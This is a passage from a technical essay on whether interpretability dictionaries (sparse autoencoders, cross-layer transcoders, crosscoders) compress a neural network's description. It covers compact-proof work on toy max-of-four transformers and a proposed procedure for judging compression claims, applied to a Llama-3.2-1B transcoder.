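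The objection is therefore right about the amount of information, and Sharkey's figure is the length of an uncompressed list. The weights and the text together are already shorter than that list, so a dictionary has to offer something else, such as a shorter way to work out what the network does from its weights.

The commenter who offered the bet expected a full explanation of a 10-terabyte model to require a manual of about 10 terabytes, or 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might reduce that by a factor of 100. At the same rate, a manual for Llama-3.2-1B, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would fill about 2,500 such books, or 25 with the reduction, while the CLT would fill 41,000.

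Sharkey thought the estimate was reasonable and suggested that AI systems could do most of the labor. He also thought the accuracy needed would depend on the use. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while interpretability methods that stay reliable when a model is trained against them might require explaining nearly all of it. The commenter accepted the plan but pointed out that a sparse description can still be enormous.

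### Proof length as a measure

One proposal is to treat an explanation as a formal proof, whose length researchers can measure. Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but no reasonable proof would be longer. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and a width of 32, for a total of 8,320 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

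The networks solve the task by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Each proof has two parts. A general argument establishes that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates a network's accuracy, and a record shows the calculation being run on one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

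| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the network's paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. With no explanation, they would have to measure 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values.

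The second proof in the table uses the fact that attention and copying follow separate paths. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from the same numbers. The proof therefore checks only the simple sequences and reuses many intermediate results, which makes it about 4 million times shorter than running every input.

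The third proof also relies on the network paying little attention to numbers well below the largest. It assumes the worst case for what the network copies from them instead of checking each one. This makes the proof 16 times shorter again, but it can no longer guarantee the right answer on many inputs that the network gets right.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained and that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Both results are correlations in a toy setting. Wu and colleagues later studied networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same proof length.

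This work makes Sharkey's argument exact, at least for a very small network. The proof with 2²¹ operations is about 250 times as long as the list of parameters, if we count one operation as one number, but it is 67 million times shorter than the proof that runs the network on every input. It therefore compresses the work of establishing how the network behaves on all its inputs, though it doesn't compress the weights.

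Proof length also accounts for the dictionary with one latent per input. This dictionary makes every attribution graph tiny, but a proof would have to check all its latents, which takes as long as checking all the inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found the explanation.

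A proof, however, has to assume the worst about anything it does not explain. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simpler approximation. The individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why small errors don't add up in a real network. If so, a fairly good explanation could still lead to a very long proof.

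### Have proofs reached sparse dictionaries?

People had to write the early proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply the explanation instead, so that one general procedure would work for many networks. Its main test case is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents and covers 17 places in the network. If each place has the model's width of 768, the crosscoder has 40 million parameters, slightly more than the network.

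The proof goes through the network layer by layer and bounds the distance between the real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction. At each layer, the distance is at most K times the previous distance plus a new error, where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose that K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four. (These numbers are invented, but they show why deep networks are difficult.)

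Some of the new error comes from interactions between latents. An MLP neuron responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs, so its output is not the sum of what each latent would produce alone. The proof approximates each neuron using only the latent that affects it most on the current token. In ordinary crosscoders, this dominant latent accounts for an average of only 30% of the total effect on a neuron.

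Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. In the middle layer, with a moderate penalty, the dominant latents alone preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder.

So far, the guarantees are meaningful only for single MLP layers. For the whole network, the bound is so loose that it guarantees nothing, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* states that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. Proof length can therefore be applied to sparse dictionaries in principle, but it can't yet show whether a dictionary for a model such as Llama-3.2-1B is worth its size.

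### Which description should be short

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* distinguishes sparse dictionaries, which are meant to give short descriptions of activations, from parameter decomposition, which is meant to give a short description of the weights that matter on each input. That description consists of the indices of the important subcomponents and the subcomponents themselves.

According to the paper, researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs. The length needed to describe the weights in use is only a stand-in for this. For example, a subcomponent that feeds one neuron takes as many numbers to describe as one that feeds thousands, though the second may be involved in a far more complicated calculation. The paper offers no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and treats finding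 one as an open problem.

An attribution graph does not meet this standard either, however short it is. It shows how strongly one node influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the network's output from the graph alone.

The paper also raises the concern that a replacement model with much wider layers can carry out computations that the original architecture could not represent. The extra parameters may describe the original network in more detail or implement a different algorithm with similar outputs. Parameter decomposition avoids this risk because every combination of its components is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

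The paper also requires that explanations of separate inputs can be combined. If one set of components is enough for one input and another set for a second, a network containing both sets should handle both inputs. Researchers could then build up an account of the whole network from explanations of single prompts, reusing components. Sharkey's argument depends on this reuse, but the paper leaves open whether its decomposition is robust enough to allow it.

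### A procedure for judging compression

Most of these disagreements become easier to resolve if anyone claiming that a dictionary compresses something specifies four things.

1. **The object described.** This could be the weights, the activations, the computation on one prompt, or the network's behaviour over a dataset.
2. **The receiver, and what the receiver already has.** A person who has the network and the dictionary needs only a short code, while one who has neither needs everything.
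3. **The error allowed.** It should reflect what the description is for. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide when dictionaries differ in width, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a wider dictionary lets more information through and so reaches a low error more easily.
4. **The rival description.** This should be the shortest known alternative that suits the same receiver and has the same error.

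*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares circuit sizes at equal error. It takes a network with mostly zero weights and an ordinary one with the same pretraining loss, and finds the smallest circuit in each that reaches a given loss on a set of simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse network are about 16 times smaller, but they do not explain the ordinary network.

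### Applying the procedure to the Llama CLT

The result for the Llama CLT depends on the object. This table sets out one reasonable version of each comparison.

| Object | Receiver already has | Error allowed | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP weights | The rest of the network | The CLT's error on new text | The original MLP layers |
| MLP outputs on a text | Nothing | The CLT's reconstruction error | Rounded activations, or the network and text |
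| Computation on one prompt | The network, CLT and labels | The graph's completeness and replacement scores | A graph of the MLPs' own neurons |
| Behaviour over a dataset | The network and dataset | A guaranteed limit on the loss | Running the network on everything |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) clearly does not compress the MLP weights. At 8 bits per parameter, the CLT takes up 163 billion bits, while the MLP layers take up 6.4 billion. To match them, the CLT would have to use about 0.3 bits per parameter. The original layers also reproduce the network exactly. If we accept errors as large as the CLT's, we can round the MLP weights more coarsely and store them in even fewer bits.

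Whether the sparse code compresses the activations depends on what it is compared with. The 16 MLP layers output 32,768 numbers per token, or 262,144 bits at 8 bits each. In the sparse code, each active latent takes 27 bits, 20 for its index and 7 for its value. The code therefore takes about 600 bits per token if the L0 of 22.5 is the total across all layers, or about 9,700 if it is the average for one layer. In either case, the bits saved exceed the decoder's 146 billion bits after fewer than 600,000 tokens.

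That comparison allows the CLT larger errors than an encoding of the raw activations. If the CLT explains 80% of the variance, encoding the raw activations with the same error would take at most 38,000 bits per token, by the formula used earlier for GPT-2. The break-even point would then rise to about 4 or 5 million tokens, but the CLT would still take fewer bits in total on a large enough text.

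However, the CLT's message is longer than one that contains the network's weights and the text. The weights of Llama-3.2-1B take up 10 billion bits and each token of text adds 17, which comes to less than the CLT's total for a text of any length. Like the GPT-2 SAE, the CLT is short only compared with other descriptions that have separate parts.

The case for compression is strongest for a single prompt. The MLP layers have 131,072 neurons, so a 20-token prompt produces 2.6 million neuron values. The CLT has 450 active latents on the same prompt, or 7,200 if its L0 is per layer. If pruning keeps a tenth of them and each label is ten words long, the labels total 450 or 7,200 words. A person can read that much, and the CLT's 20 billion parameters do not add to the reading.

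But most of the 2.6 million neuron values may not matter, so the explanation should be compared with a pruned graph of neurons that has the same scores. The evidence on whether dictionaries beat neurons in this comparison is mixed. The labels may also describe the latents poorly. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by replacing the real values of an SAE's latents with values predicted from simple text patterns that described each latent. At best, the network then did better than a model that predicts each token from only the one before it, but it lost most of what the SAE had captured. These patterns are cruder than a good written label, so the result probably underestimates what labels can convey.

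Nobody knows whether a larger explanation can compress a network's behaviour over a dataset. Running Llama-3.2-1B on 25 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has 515 billion pairs of latents in different layers, and computing the fixed connection between every pair would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is 30,000 times fewer. An explanation could therefore be much larger than the network and still take far fewer operations than running the network on the whole dataset.

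Such an account needs more than the connections, though, because attention determines which of them matter on a given prompt, and whether a latent becomes active depends on all its inputs together. A proof would have to cover both and bound the errors that build up over 16 layers. The crosscoder proofs do not yet do this for a model with 33 million parameters.
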